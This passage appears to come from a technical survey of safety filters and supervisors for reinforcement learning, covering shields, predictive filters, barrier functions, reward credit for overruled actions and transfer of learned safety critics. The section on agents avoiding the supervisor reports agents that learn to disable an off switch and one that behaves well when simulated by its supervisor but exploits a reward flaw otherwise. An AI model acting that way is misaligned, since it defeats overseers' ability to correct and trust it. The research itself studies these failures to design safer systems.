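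Recovery RL reduced violations but did not eliminate them. In the simpler block task, the fallback policy was already in control during more than 95% of the remaining violations. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or in a situation the fallback policy couldn't resolve. On the surgical robot, the fallback policy was never in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had not detected the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a person when a good fallback policy is hard to learn. That would help in the block task but not on the robot, where the critic would not have triggered the call.

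A handover can also make movement jerky. Suppose the task policy keeps proposing to accelerate and the fallback always brakes at 8 m/s². The car brakes hard for six steps, until it is slow enough to accelerate safely for one step. It does so and then has to brake hard again. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, call this pattern chattering, in which a controller keeps pushing against a limit and the supervisor keeps stopping it.

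### Correcting as little as possible

The third approach looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one. A *predictive safety filter* tests an action by searching for a complete plan that begins with it and ends somewhere safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, solve this problem at every step:

minimise ‖a₀ − a_task‖ over a₀, a₁, …, a_(N−1)

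subject to

- s₀ is the present state, and sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, aᵢ)
- every sᵢ and aᵢ stays within its limits
- s_N lies in the terminal set

The function f is a model of the system, and N is the number of steps in the plan. The terminal set is a small region in which a simple controller is known to keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter executes only a₀ and plans again at the next step. If some plan begins with the proposed action, the minimum is zero and the action passes unchanged.

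For the car, the terminal set can be standing still before the curb. With N = 14, the filter finds that no plan beginning with acceleration or coasting stops in time, so it executes the first step of a plan that begins with braking at 2 m/s². The rest of that plan is full braking for more than a second, because braking so gently at first uses up all 75 centimetres of spare distance. A ten-step plan can slow the car by at most 8 m/s, so with N = 10 the filter would never have let it reach 10 m/s.

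Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than five degrees past the top. The terminal set was a region around the hanging position, where the pendulum needs no torque to stay safe. The agent learned the swing in eight episodes, about 30 seconds of operation, without breaking a limit. The same learning policy overshot without the filter.

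The pendulum's model came from data and was inaccurate at first. To allow for errors, the filter also confined plans to regions where the model was reliable and tightened the limits for each later step. With this test's settings, the limits had shrunk by 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. A poor model therefore makes the filter less permissive, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved.

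A *control barrier function* makes a correction without planning a whole trajectory. It is a function h(s) that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its boundary, and the supervisor accepts an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where the designer chooses α > 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does, so the system can approach the boundary without crossing it.

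For the car, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/(2b), now 0.75 metres. Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/b), where a is the acceleration and b the greatest possible braking, 8 m/s². With v = 10, the condition becomes

10 · (1 + a/8) ≤ 0.75 · α

With α = 10 per second, the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or more, as it does with the predictive filter. The minimum rises to 5 m/s² with α = 5 and 7.4 m/s² with α = 1. But a supervisor with a small α would have slowed the car before it got here. At a steady 10 metres per second, the supervisor first requires braking 16.25 metres from the curb with α = 1, compared with 7.25 metres with α = 10. A smaller α therefore makes braking smoother but intervention earlier.

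Finding h is the hard part. The obvious choice for the car, its distance from the curb, fails because that distance changes at the rate −v, whatever the brake is doing at that instant. In general, the command must appear directly in the rate of change of h, though extended versions of the method handle other cases (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) turns a safe set that engineers have already computed into a barrier function. Filters based on such sets usually act only at the boundary, but this one has a single setting for how early it intervenes.

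The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues is the cheapest way to correct an action. For each quantity c that must stay below a limit C, such as the temperature in a data centre, a small network reads the state and outputs a vector g(s), which describes how the action changes c over one step:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Since this model is linear in the action, the nearest acceptable action follows from a formula:

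a* = a_task − λ · g(s), with λ = max{ 0, (c(s) + g(s) · a_task − C) / (g(s) · g(s)) }

The numerator is how far the proposed action would overshoot the limit. If there is no overshoot, λ is zero and the action passes. With several limits, the layer corrects for the one with the largest λ, which gives the right answer only if at most one limit matters at a time.

Variety in the training data matters more than how easy the data are to predict. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at every step, the network predicted the change in c more accurately, but the resulting layer was worse at preventing violations.

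Looking one step ahead is enough when the action sets the velocity directly, as in Dalal and colleagues' ball tasks, but not for a car, which has inertia. Suppose the layer has to keep the car at least one metre from the curb and predicts each step perfectly. It would let the car accelerate when it is seven metres from the curb and first intervene at about two. At 1.9 metres, its correction would require braking at 20 m/s², two and a half times what the road allows, because the formula does not check whether the car can carry out the correction. Dalal and colleagues allowed for inertia by moving the limits inward. A margin of a twentieth of the corridor's width was enough for their spaceship, but the car would need more than six metres at this speed.

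### What each method needs

| Supervisor | What the car does | What it needs beforehand | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Brakes at 2, 4 or 8 m/s² | Written specification, coarse model | Look up permitted actions |
| Recovery RL | Brakes at 8 m/s² if the critic sees far enough ahead | Recorded violations | Run one or two networks, or plan with a learned model |
| Predictive filter | Brakes at 2 m/s² | Model with error bounds, terminal set | Optimise a whole plan |
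| Control barrier function | Brakes at 2 to 7.4 m/s², depending on α | Model, barrier function | Solve a small optimisation problem |
| One-step safety layer | Accelerates, unless the limit lies far enough from the curb | Records of varied actions | Evaluate a formula |

Planning ahead can slow training substantially. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone with a predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead, 50 times a second. A training step took between 12 and 15 milliseconds, compared with 2.3 without the filter. They note that a control barrier function can be much faster, but that designing one is still an active area of research. They also tried the one-step safety layer, but training did not converge, probably because the task had many state variables and was hard to keep safe.

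Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of intervention on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All three prevented every violation. Replacing the action gave the best average performance and was the simplest to build. This suggests that staying close to the proposed action is not necessarily best for learning, but the supervisor in both tasks had an accurate model and a safe set computed in advance, so the result provides little evidence about learned critics. Replacement is also sometimes the only practical choice. In a complex, fast-changing scene, the supervisor may not have time to work out all the safe actions, but it can keep one cautious controller available.

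Older methods from control theory remain in use alongside learned ones. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists predictive control and control barrier functions among the tools that recur in ten years of research combining control with machine learning. According to the overview, model-free reinforcement learning, which works without a model of the system, provides no safety guarantee of its own.

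### When no safe action is left

With an exact safe set and a correct model, there is always a safe action. In practice, the road may be slicker than the model assumes, or two limits may conflict. Suppose a truck is following so closely that the car must not brake harder than 4 m/s², but a barrier function with α = 5 requires at least 5 m/s². No command satisfies both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which, for systems with linear dynamics, some command always satisfies both the safety limits and the motor limits. It also identifies conflicts between them that no tuning can remove.

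The learned methods do not handle this problem separately. Recovery RL executes the fallback policy's action without checking whether its risk is below the threshold. SQRL's sampling rule would keep drawing forever if every action exceeded the threshold, so a working system needs a limit on the number of draws.

If Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter finds no new plan of full length, it continues with the remainder of its previous plan, which still leads to the terminal set. When that plan runs out, the terminal set's controller takes over. If the car's filter failed to find a new plan just after the gentle braking, the car would follow the old plan and brake fully until it stopped.

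This works only as long as the real system stays close to the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, because its plans may exceed the limits for a penalty. These plans steer the system back to states where the original filter works. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues likewise let their drone's filter exceed the limits for a penalty. The drone violated a limit in about 0.2% of training steps, which they attribute to this relaxation.

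Fang and colleagues' supervisor corrects a rejected action to the nearest one that leads into a precomputed set of states. If there is none, it hands control to a backup controller. The backup controller may leave the set for a while, provided that it breaks no limit on the way and eventually returns. This makes suitable sets easier to find and store than if the system had to be able to stay inside them at every step. Fang and colleagues prove that the system never breaks a limit if an action leading into the set exists at the start and disturbances stay within the assumed bounds.

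## What does the agent learn from an action that was overruled?

When a supervisor overrules the task policy, the agent receives the reward for the supervisor's action rather than for the action the policy proposed. In the earlier example, the car is seven metres from the curb and moving at 10 metres per second. Suppose the reward for each step is the distance covered in metres. The task policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², but the supervisor brakes at 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the car has covered 0.99 metres and slowed to 9.8 metres per second. The learning algorithm has to credit the reward of 0.99 either to accelerating, which the policy proposed, or to braking, which the car did.

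### The filtered environment

The simplest choice is to credit the proposal and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, r(s, a) the reward, and φ(s, a) the supervisor's output. The filtered environment has its own transition probabilities and rewards:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

As long as φ stays fixed, the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, and Oh and colleagues prove that the usual convergence guarantees still hold. If the supervisor is still learning, the same command may have a different effect later in training, which makes old records misleading. *FAITH* (2026) trains the supervisor and the task policy together. It updates the task policy only from fresh runs, but trains the safety critic and the filter on stored data that includes earlier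 failures. This keeps the critic and the filter from forgetting those failures as the task policy changes.

If the agent credits the reward to the action it proposed, it can't distinguish between proposals that the supervisor replaces with the same action. Near the curb, the supervisor replaces both coasting and accelerating with braking at 2 m/s², so both proposals earn 0.99 and lead to the same next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A proposal far outside the safe range earns the same return as one just outside it, so the agent has no incentive to move its proposals toward that range.

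Engineers can also make the supervisor the last layer of the task policy and compute how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. If the car proposes 2.1 m/s² instead of 2, it still brakes at 2, so the gradient is zero and this step gives the policy no direction in which to improve. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same for both arrangements. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the supervisor was part of the policy. But with suitable corrections to the training objective, that arrangement matched or beat the filtered environment on a range of tasks.

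### Five ways to record the step

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record an overruled action, and a fifth is to treat the intervention as the end of the run. The table applies them to the car, with a penalty of 0.01 times the square of the correction. Going from +2 to −2 m/s² is a correction of 4, so the penalty is 0.16.

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward | Recorded outcome |
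|---|---|---|---|
| Store the proposal | Accelerate | 0.99 | Car slows down |
| Store the executed action | Brake | 0.99 | Car slows down |
| Store the proposal with a penalty | Accelerate | 0.83 | Car slows down |
| Store both | Accelerate; brake | 0.83; 0.99 | Car slows down |
| End the run | Accelerate | −1 | Nothing further |

From the first record, the agent learns that accelerating here is as good as braking, which is true only while the supervisor is on. The second record is accurate about braking but contains nothing about accelerating. If no record ever shows the result of accelerating, the agent can only guess its value, and if that guess is too high, the agent may keep proposing to accelerate.

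Storing the executed action also restricts the choice of algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), make an action more likely if it did better than expected, and their calculations assume that the current policy chose the action. That assumption is false when the supervisor brakes instead. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions the current policy did not choose, so they can use either kind of record.

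A penalty gives different rewards to proposals that aliasing would otherwise make look equally good. Coasting needs a correction of only 2 m/s², so its recorded reward is 0.95, compared with 0.83 for accelerating and 0.99 for braking at 2 m/s². This gives the agent a reason to move its proposals toward the safe range even before any fall inside it. Storing both records the better action as well as the penalised proposal.

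Krasowski and colleagues compared the first four methods on a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Storing the proposal with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. On average, agents trained this way also outperformed agents trained without a supervisor. Storing the executed action, alone or with the penalised proposal, helped when the supervisor chose the nearest safe action but hurt when it chose a safe action at random. This may be because a random replacement has little to do with the action the policy proposed.

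### Penalising corrections on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested correction penalties on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, using PPO and a predictive safety filter. They made three changes to ordinary training. The filter checked every training action, and the reward became

r − α · ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They also drew a new starting state whenever the filter could find no safe plan from the first one, so that no episode began in a lost position.

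In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight. The limits on its position were 5% tighter than the figure, so it could not follow the whole path without breaking them. It earned up to one point at each of the 250 steps for staying close to the path. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 safe starting states. The table gives average returns with and without the filter, along with a measure of how abruptly the commands changed, which rises with chattering.

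| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Abruptness with filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Ordinary, violations cost 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
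| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Only the effect on violations during training is large. The returns with the filter differ little relative to their standard deviations of 13 to 17 points, and an ordinary penalty for violations was enough to remove most of the chattering. A stronger correction penalty made the flight even smoother, but at α = 100 the drone flew cautiously and tracked the path less well.

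With filtering and safe starts, the drone also reached 80% of its final return ten times faster than with ordinary training and passed 200 points in 2.5 times fewer steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching 200 points took roughly twice the computing time. That is not worthwhile in a fast simulator but could be on a real drone, where every step takes flying time and risks a crash.

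The researchers then flew each policy five times on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. The drone had to complete two figure-eights in 15 seconds, for at most 375 points. The policy from ordinary training without a penalty scored 263.5, the one from ordinary training with a penalty of 1 for each violation scored 311.7, and the one trained with the filter and α = 1 scored 316.1. The ordinary policy with the penalty flew more smoothly than the one trained with the filter, with an abruptness of 144 compared with 200. All the policies had been trained in a simulator, so the flights did not test learning on a real drone. In the simulator, the version trained with the filter violated limits in 6.3% of steps, compared with 14.3% for the ordinary version with the penalty.

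### When an intervention ends the run

SAILR, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), penalizes a rejected action and also ends the agent's record there. The action gets a reward of −1, and a fallback policy takes over without adding to the record. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent earns 0 for the rest of the run after a failure, so an intervention is worse for it than a failure.

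SAILR's supervisor compares the risk of the proposed action with that of the fallback policy. It intervenes if

Q(s, a_task) − Q(s, a_fallback) > η

where Q is the estimated probability of failure if the fallback policy takes over afterwards, and η is the extra risk that the designer tolerates. Suppose the road is icy and the proposed action has a risk of 0.32, compared with 0.30 for the fallback. A supervisor with a fixed risk threshold of 0.1 would reject the proposal even though the fallback is hardly safer. With η = 0.05, SAILR lets the agent proceed and learn something.

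Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the learned policy when it runs *without* the supervisor. If the risk estimates are exact, the bounds are

best return − learned return ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

learned failure risk ≤ fallback's failure risk + η/(1 − γ) + ε

P is the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, and ε measures how far the agent is from solving its training problem, in which interventions end the run. The discount factor γ applies to both probabilities and returns.

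With γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100. If the best policy would trigger an intervention with probability 0.01, the supervisor lowers the agent's return by at most 2. If the probability is 0.5, the bound on this loss is 100, so it guarantees nothing. The second bound is just as sensitive, since tolerating an extra risk of 0.001 at each step can add 0.1 to the overall probability of failure.

The proof also requires that the agent always has at least one action the supervisor would accept. Otherwise, the best policy in training might be to collect rewards on the way to a state with no such action and receive the −1 there. Comparing actions with the fallback meets this requirement, because the safest available action is never riskier than the fallback's action.

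One of the experiments shows what can happen when the requirement fails. The task was to make a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, move forward as fast as possible while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. One supervisor used a simple rule that predicted the height after the next action. It prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe without the supervisor. Wagener and colleagues think this was probably because the rule sometimes left the agent with no acceptable action. Supervisors that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe on their own. In this task, SAILR caused orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than three methods based on cost limits, and its final performance was comparable to that of constrained policy optimisation, the best-known of the three.

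### Does the agent have an incentive to avoid the supervisor?

SAILR gives the agent a strong reason to avoid interventions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ask when an agent has a reason to avoid them even without a penalty. They extend the Markov decision process with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent a supervisor, a person at an off switch or a damaged motor. The learning algorithm has access to the executed action.

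Their analysis turns on how an algorithm estimates the value of the next state s′. Each of three standard algorithms moves its estimate for the executed action toward the reward plus γ times one of these values:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action in s′, whether or not a supervisor would allow it.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, before any modification.
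- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually executed in s′.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore the supervisor and converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified the actions. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions, because they lower its value estimates for the states where they occur, but it ignores the possibility that its present action will be overruled. Evolution strategies, which try many versions of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, account for both.

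These differences give the agents different incentives. In one test, a person could stop an agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first took a detour to disable the off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, because an interruption did not lower the value they assigned to walking toward the goal. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to disable it. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored this effect and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to avoid it.

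An evolution strategy can also change its proposals to get past a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt built a task in which the supervisor simulated the agent's policy and stopped the real agent if the simulated one exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw outside it. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, and the supervisor caught it every time. Q-learning earned less reward as a result, but its behaviour made the flaw obvious.

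The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa assume that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely many times. A supervisor that always blocks acceleration near the curb violates this assumption, so theory doesn't determine what value Q-learning will learn for accelerating there.

The choice of which action to record can also cancel the effect of choosing a particular algorithm. If Q-learning stores the proposed action, it treats interventions as part of the environment and adapts to them. Langlois and Everitt point out that it would then avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, an agent in a filtered environment has an incentive to avoid interventions that reduce its reward, and a correction penalty strengthens that incentive. The designer hopes that the agent will respond by braking earlier, but it may instead find situations that the supervisor misjudges,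 as the Road Runner agent did when it waited in the corner of the screen.

### Can the supervisor be removed after training?

In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' tests, the policy that performed best with the filter on scored 214 points with it and 31 without it, because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections during training. With α = 10, the average return was the same with or without the filter, but returns without it varied widely between runs, and every version broke some limits without it. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that the safety guarantee applies to the filtered action and so does not extend to the policy alone. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter in training and in operation, so that the task policy can learn strategies that rarely trigger it.

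Keeping the supervisor after training is not always practical, because it may need too much computing time or accurate measurements that are available only in a simulator. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted a humanoid robot to work without a filter, which is hard to use when a real robot's estimate of its own state is noisy. They used a control barrier function to filter the policies' actions during training and added two penalties to the reward. One penalized proposed actions that violated the barrier condition, and the other grew with the size of the correction, up to a fixed limit.

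They first tested the components on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalties | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalties only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter performed worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained with no safety measure. Most of the improvement in unfiltered performance came from the penalties. Adding the filter to the penalties during training raised success by less than one percentage point, or by about four points when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion. The filter's clearer benefit was preventing violations during training, which the penalties alone did not do.

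The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned in simulation and then ran without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. For stairs, the barrier was the distance between the toe and the next riser. The robot climbed 30-centimetre steps, but stumbled on them when it ran a policy trained without the filter and penalties. These were demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues give success rates only for the simulated point robot. Even there, switching off the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

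Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, study teams of robots, where removing the filter has a larger benefit. The filter needs every robot's position and proposed action as input. For 20 robots it takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for each robot's own policy. But when they trained a team with the filter on, using soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm, and then removed the filter, robots collided in 98% of episodes.

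They trace the failure to two gaps in the training data. Because of action aliasing, the algorithm overestimates the value of unsafe proposals. The filter also keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the policy never learns how to handle them. Penalizing corrections addresses the overestimation, but it gives the agent no experience of near-collisions.

The method fills the two gaps separately. The policy learns only from executed actions, using implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that never estimates the value of an action missing from the data. For the missing states, a program places simulated robots close to one another or to an obstacle and moving toward it. The program then queries the filter for the correct action, and the policy learns to imitate that action. No robot has to act in these states, so training remains free of collisions.

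The resulting policies used only what each robot could sense nearby, and they had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test episodes without a filter. This result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about one in 600 episodes. Policies trained with CBF-RL, a method designed for single robots, collided in up to 44% of episodes under the same conditions. When the new policies received the whole scene instead of local measurements, they collided in up to 8.3% of episodes in the most crowded setting, so the method's success also depends on what the policy observes.

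Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far imperfect imitation can take a robot into the safety margin around an obstacle. The limit applies to robots whose commands set their velocity directly. If the policy never violates the barrier condition by more than ν metres per second, a robot that starts outside the margin can enter it by at most ν/α metres, however long it runs. With ν = 0.05 and α = 1 per second, that is five centimetres, so a margin wider than five centimetres rules out a collision. To turn the training error into a probability of collision, they have to assume that the artificial near-collisions cover the states that the robots later meet. That assumption seems less likely to hold in larger teams. A policy trained with three robots could run in teams of twenty, but it stayed free of collisions only in teams of up to eight.

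## Can safety learned in simulation or on an easy task protect the learning of a new one?

The car's safe set, d ≥ v²/(2b), depends on its distance from the curb, its speed and its brakes, but not on the reward. A supervisor built on this rule therefore works as well for a car learning to park as for one learning to race. Engineers can hope to learn what is dangerous once, in a setting where failures do little harm, and reuse that knowledge for each new task.

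Safety learned in simulation or on an easy task can carry over as the safety critic, the cautious policy learned alongside it, or the set of allowed actions in each state, which is usually represented by a critic plus a threshold. All of these stay valid only while the failure states and the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state, stay the same. For example, a supervisor trained only to avoid curbs won't have learned to brake for a cyclist. Some changes in the dynamics only make the old supervisor too cautious. If new tyres raise the car's braking from 8 to 10 m/s², it still reserves 31 metres for a stop from 80 km/h when 25 would do. A slick road is dangerous because the car needs more distance to stop than the supervisor reserves.

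The reward can still matter indirectly, because it changes the policy on which a safety critic's estimates depend. A robot rewarded for speed may follow one long stride with another, whereas the walking robot that supplied the critic's data slowed down after a long stride. The critic's risk estimate for the first stride is then too low. A worst-case critic avoids this problem.

### Practising first, filtering later

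In SQRL, the algorithm of Srinivasan and colleagues, both stages use the same states, actions and failure test, but the reward and starting states can differ.

In the first stage, the agent learns an easier task in a setting where failure is acceptable. Soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm, rewards randomness, or *entropy*, in the policy, so the agent keeps trying varied actions, including dangerous ones. Periodically, the critic trains on a few supervised episodes that stay close to the risk threshold. The engineer also tunes the threshold and the critic's discount factor at this stage, because poor settings would cause serious failures later.

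In theory, the critic estimates the risk for a supervised agent, but the program computes its training targets with next actions from the unsupervised policy. Early in training, the critic predicts that most actions will fail, so a supervisor that relied on it would reject most of the safe ones. Supervised runs should remove this pessimism, but using the unsupervised policy's actions brings some of it back. For the robot approaching the platform edge, this pulls the estimated risk from 0.05 toward 0.275.

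In the second stage, the agent starts from the first-stage policy, and the supervisor masks risky actions. In practice, it draws a fixed number of candidate actions, discards those whose risk exceeds the threshold and picks from the rest, preferring those with higher probability under the policy. If every candidate is too risky, it executes the least risky one, so the search always ends. These least risky actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could collect in the rest of the episode.

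Training also moves the policy itself toward acceptable proposals. SQRL maximises the expected value of

r(s, a) + α · H(π) + ν · (ε − Q̂(s, a))

where r is the new task's reward, H(π) the entropy of the policy π, Q̂ the critic's estimate of the risk and ε the risk threshold. The program adjusts the weights α and ν. With ε = 0.1 and ν = 2, a proposal with a risk of 0.3 costs 0.4 points, while one with a risk of 0.05 earns 0.1. The program raises ν while the average risk of the proposals exceeds the threshold and lowers it otherwise.

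### Three simulated tests of SQRL

In the navigation test, the agent can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer path around them. Random noise disturbs its movements. The second test uses the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, and the third uses a five-fingered hand that turns a cube.

| Task | First stage | New task | Failures while learning the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
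| Navigation | 50,000 steps | Reach a fixed goal | About 1% |
| Quadruped | 500,000 steps at 0.3 m/s | Run at 0.4 m/s | About 5%, against roughly three times that without the critic |
| Cube rotation | 1,000,000 steps of quarter turns | Turn the cube half as far again | Fewest drops of all methods |

The agent without a critic and the agents using four earlier safety methods had the same pre-training as the agent with the critic, so a safe starting policy alone doesn't explain the difference. The critic's value is less clear on the cube task, where it was too cautious. The agent without it dropped the cube more often but earned more reward.

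Both stages ran in the same simulator, usually with the same dynamics. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the method still worked when they raised the friction under the quadruped's feet by 25% for the second stage, and when they randomised the friction and the masses of the body and legs. The friction test is harder to interpret for the quadruped than it would be for the car, because extra grip can make a legged robot trip but would only make the car's supervisor too cautious. Neither test measures how well a supervisor learned in simulation protects a physical robot.

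The researchers also compared two risk thresholds on the bridge, with stronger noise. At 0.05 the agent took the long way around the pits, and at 0.2 it went straight between them. Both results were consistent over several trials, so the threshold controls how much risk the agent takes.

The number is a discounted probability of falling, not a plain one. The critic's discount factor in this task was 0.65, so a certain fall k steps ahead counts as 0.65ᵏ. With a threshold of 0.2, a supervisor with a perfect critic would reject an action that leads to a certain fall only if the fall is at most three steps away. With a threshold of 0.05, the limit is six steps. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the supervisor stricter and lets it respond to falls further ahead. The quadruped's settings, a threshold of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.7, also give about six steps of warning, which may account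 for some of its remaining falls.

### Why a finite penalty can be enough

SQRL keeps the reward and the risk of failure in separate functions. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) asked in *Safe Value Functions* whether one value function could cover both if the designer subtracts a penalty p for each failure. Their result concerns the policy that is optimal once learning has finished.

They prove that, for a system without randomness, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe, provided that all lost states lead to failure within a fixed number of steps, T. A policy that stays in the safe set never pays the penalty, so raising p leaves its return unchanged. A policy that leaves the set must pay within T steps, and discounting can shrink the payment to no less than γᵀ · p. The designer can therefore raise p until leaving the safe set is always the worse choice. The following value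 is high enough:

p* = [ R_lost · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

The first term is the most reward an agent could collect on the way to failure. R_lost is the highest reward per step in a lost state, and R_out is the highest reward for any action taken outside the safe set or leading out of it. R_in is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside the set, and V_min is the lowest value of any safe state. Any penalty above p* works, and a larger one does not make the optimal policy more cautious.

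For example, a car with a top speed of 80 km/h that earns one point per metre can earn at most 2.22 points per step and needs up to 28 steps to stop. The lowest safe value is zero, for a car already standing at the curb. With γ = 0.99, the penalty p* is about 77 points. With γ = 0.9, the agent earns less before the crash but also discounts the crash much more, so p* rises to about 450. An agent needs a larger penalty if it is short-sighted or if its failures take longer to unfold. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing the earliest sign that failure has become inevitable, such as a robot tipping past the point of recovery, rather than its impact with the floor.

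The size of the penalty needed also depends on the reward function. In the paper's simulated example, a satellite must hold a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it earns a point only when it is at rest at the right distance, any penalty above zero is enough. If it also earns points for passing through that distance at high speed, some lost states become attractive, and the penalty has to reach 111.

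If the task reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty for failure works. Safe states then have a value of zero, and lost states, from which failure is unavoidable, have a negative value, so the sign of the value function identifies the safe set. An agent that learns only to avoid failure therefore produces a supervisor that doesn't depend on any particular task.

The result does not hold when some risk is allowed. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy within the risk limit takes a dangerous action one time in ten. Only a penalty of exactly 10 makes that policy optimal, and at that penalty every other mix of actions is equally good, including one that always fails. They also leave open whether the guarantee holds when a neural network approximates the value function, since correcting the value of a lost state can also change the values of nearby safe states.

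### A supervisor learned with no task reward

Tseng (2021) tried the idea with neural networks in *Learning on Safe Value Functions*, a student project report from RWTH Aachen University. Tseng called the learned component a "safety supervisor".

In the first stage, the agent gets no task reward, only a penalty for failure and soft actor-critic's entropy bonus. The program keeps raising the penalty as long as its records contain failures. After training, the supervisor allows every action for which the lower of two critics' value estimates is positive. In the second stage, the new agent starts with the policy and critic from the first stage and may execute only actions the supervisor allows.

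The zero threshold rests on the claim that the entropy bonus is always positive, which gives safe actions a positive value. Entropy is positive when the agent chooses with some randomness from a finite list of actions, but it can be negative when actions are continuous. For example, a thrust drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.8 has an entropy of ln 0.8, or about −0.22. A safe action could then receive a negative value, and the supervisor would block it. The sign of the entropy also depends on the units used for thrust.

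The entropy bonus also weakens what the theory guarantees for finite penalties. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that the optimal policy with the bonus gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones, however large the penalty. A large enough penalty can bring the probability of fatal actions as close to zero as the designer likes. Once the penalty exceeds some finite size, the policy's most likely action is the same as if failure were forbidden, so an agent that always takes that action is safe. In the paper's experiments, a stronger bonus kept the most likely path farther from a cliff, because an agent at the edge has fewer safe actions to choose from.

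Tseng also uses a "virtual step" for cases where the supervisor allows no action. The policy chooses an action anyway, but the program does not execute it. Instead, the program records that the action led to the nearest failure state and resets the environment. The agent learns from this record without causing a real failure.

This works in a simulator, which can stop at any moment. A falling physical pendulum would keep falling, so a real system would need a fallback policy at this point. The reported failure rates therefore leave out some situations that could have ended in failure.

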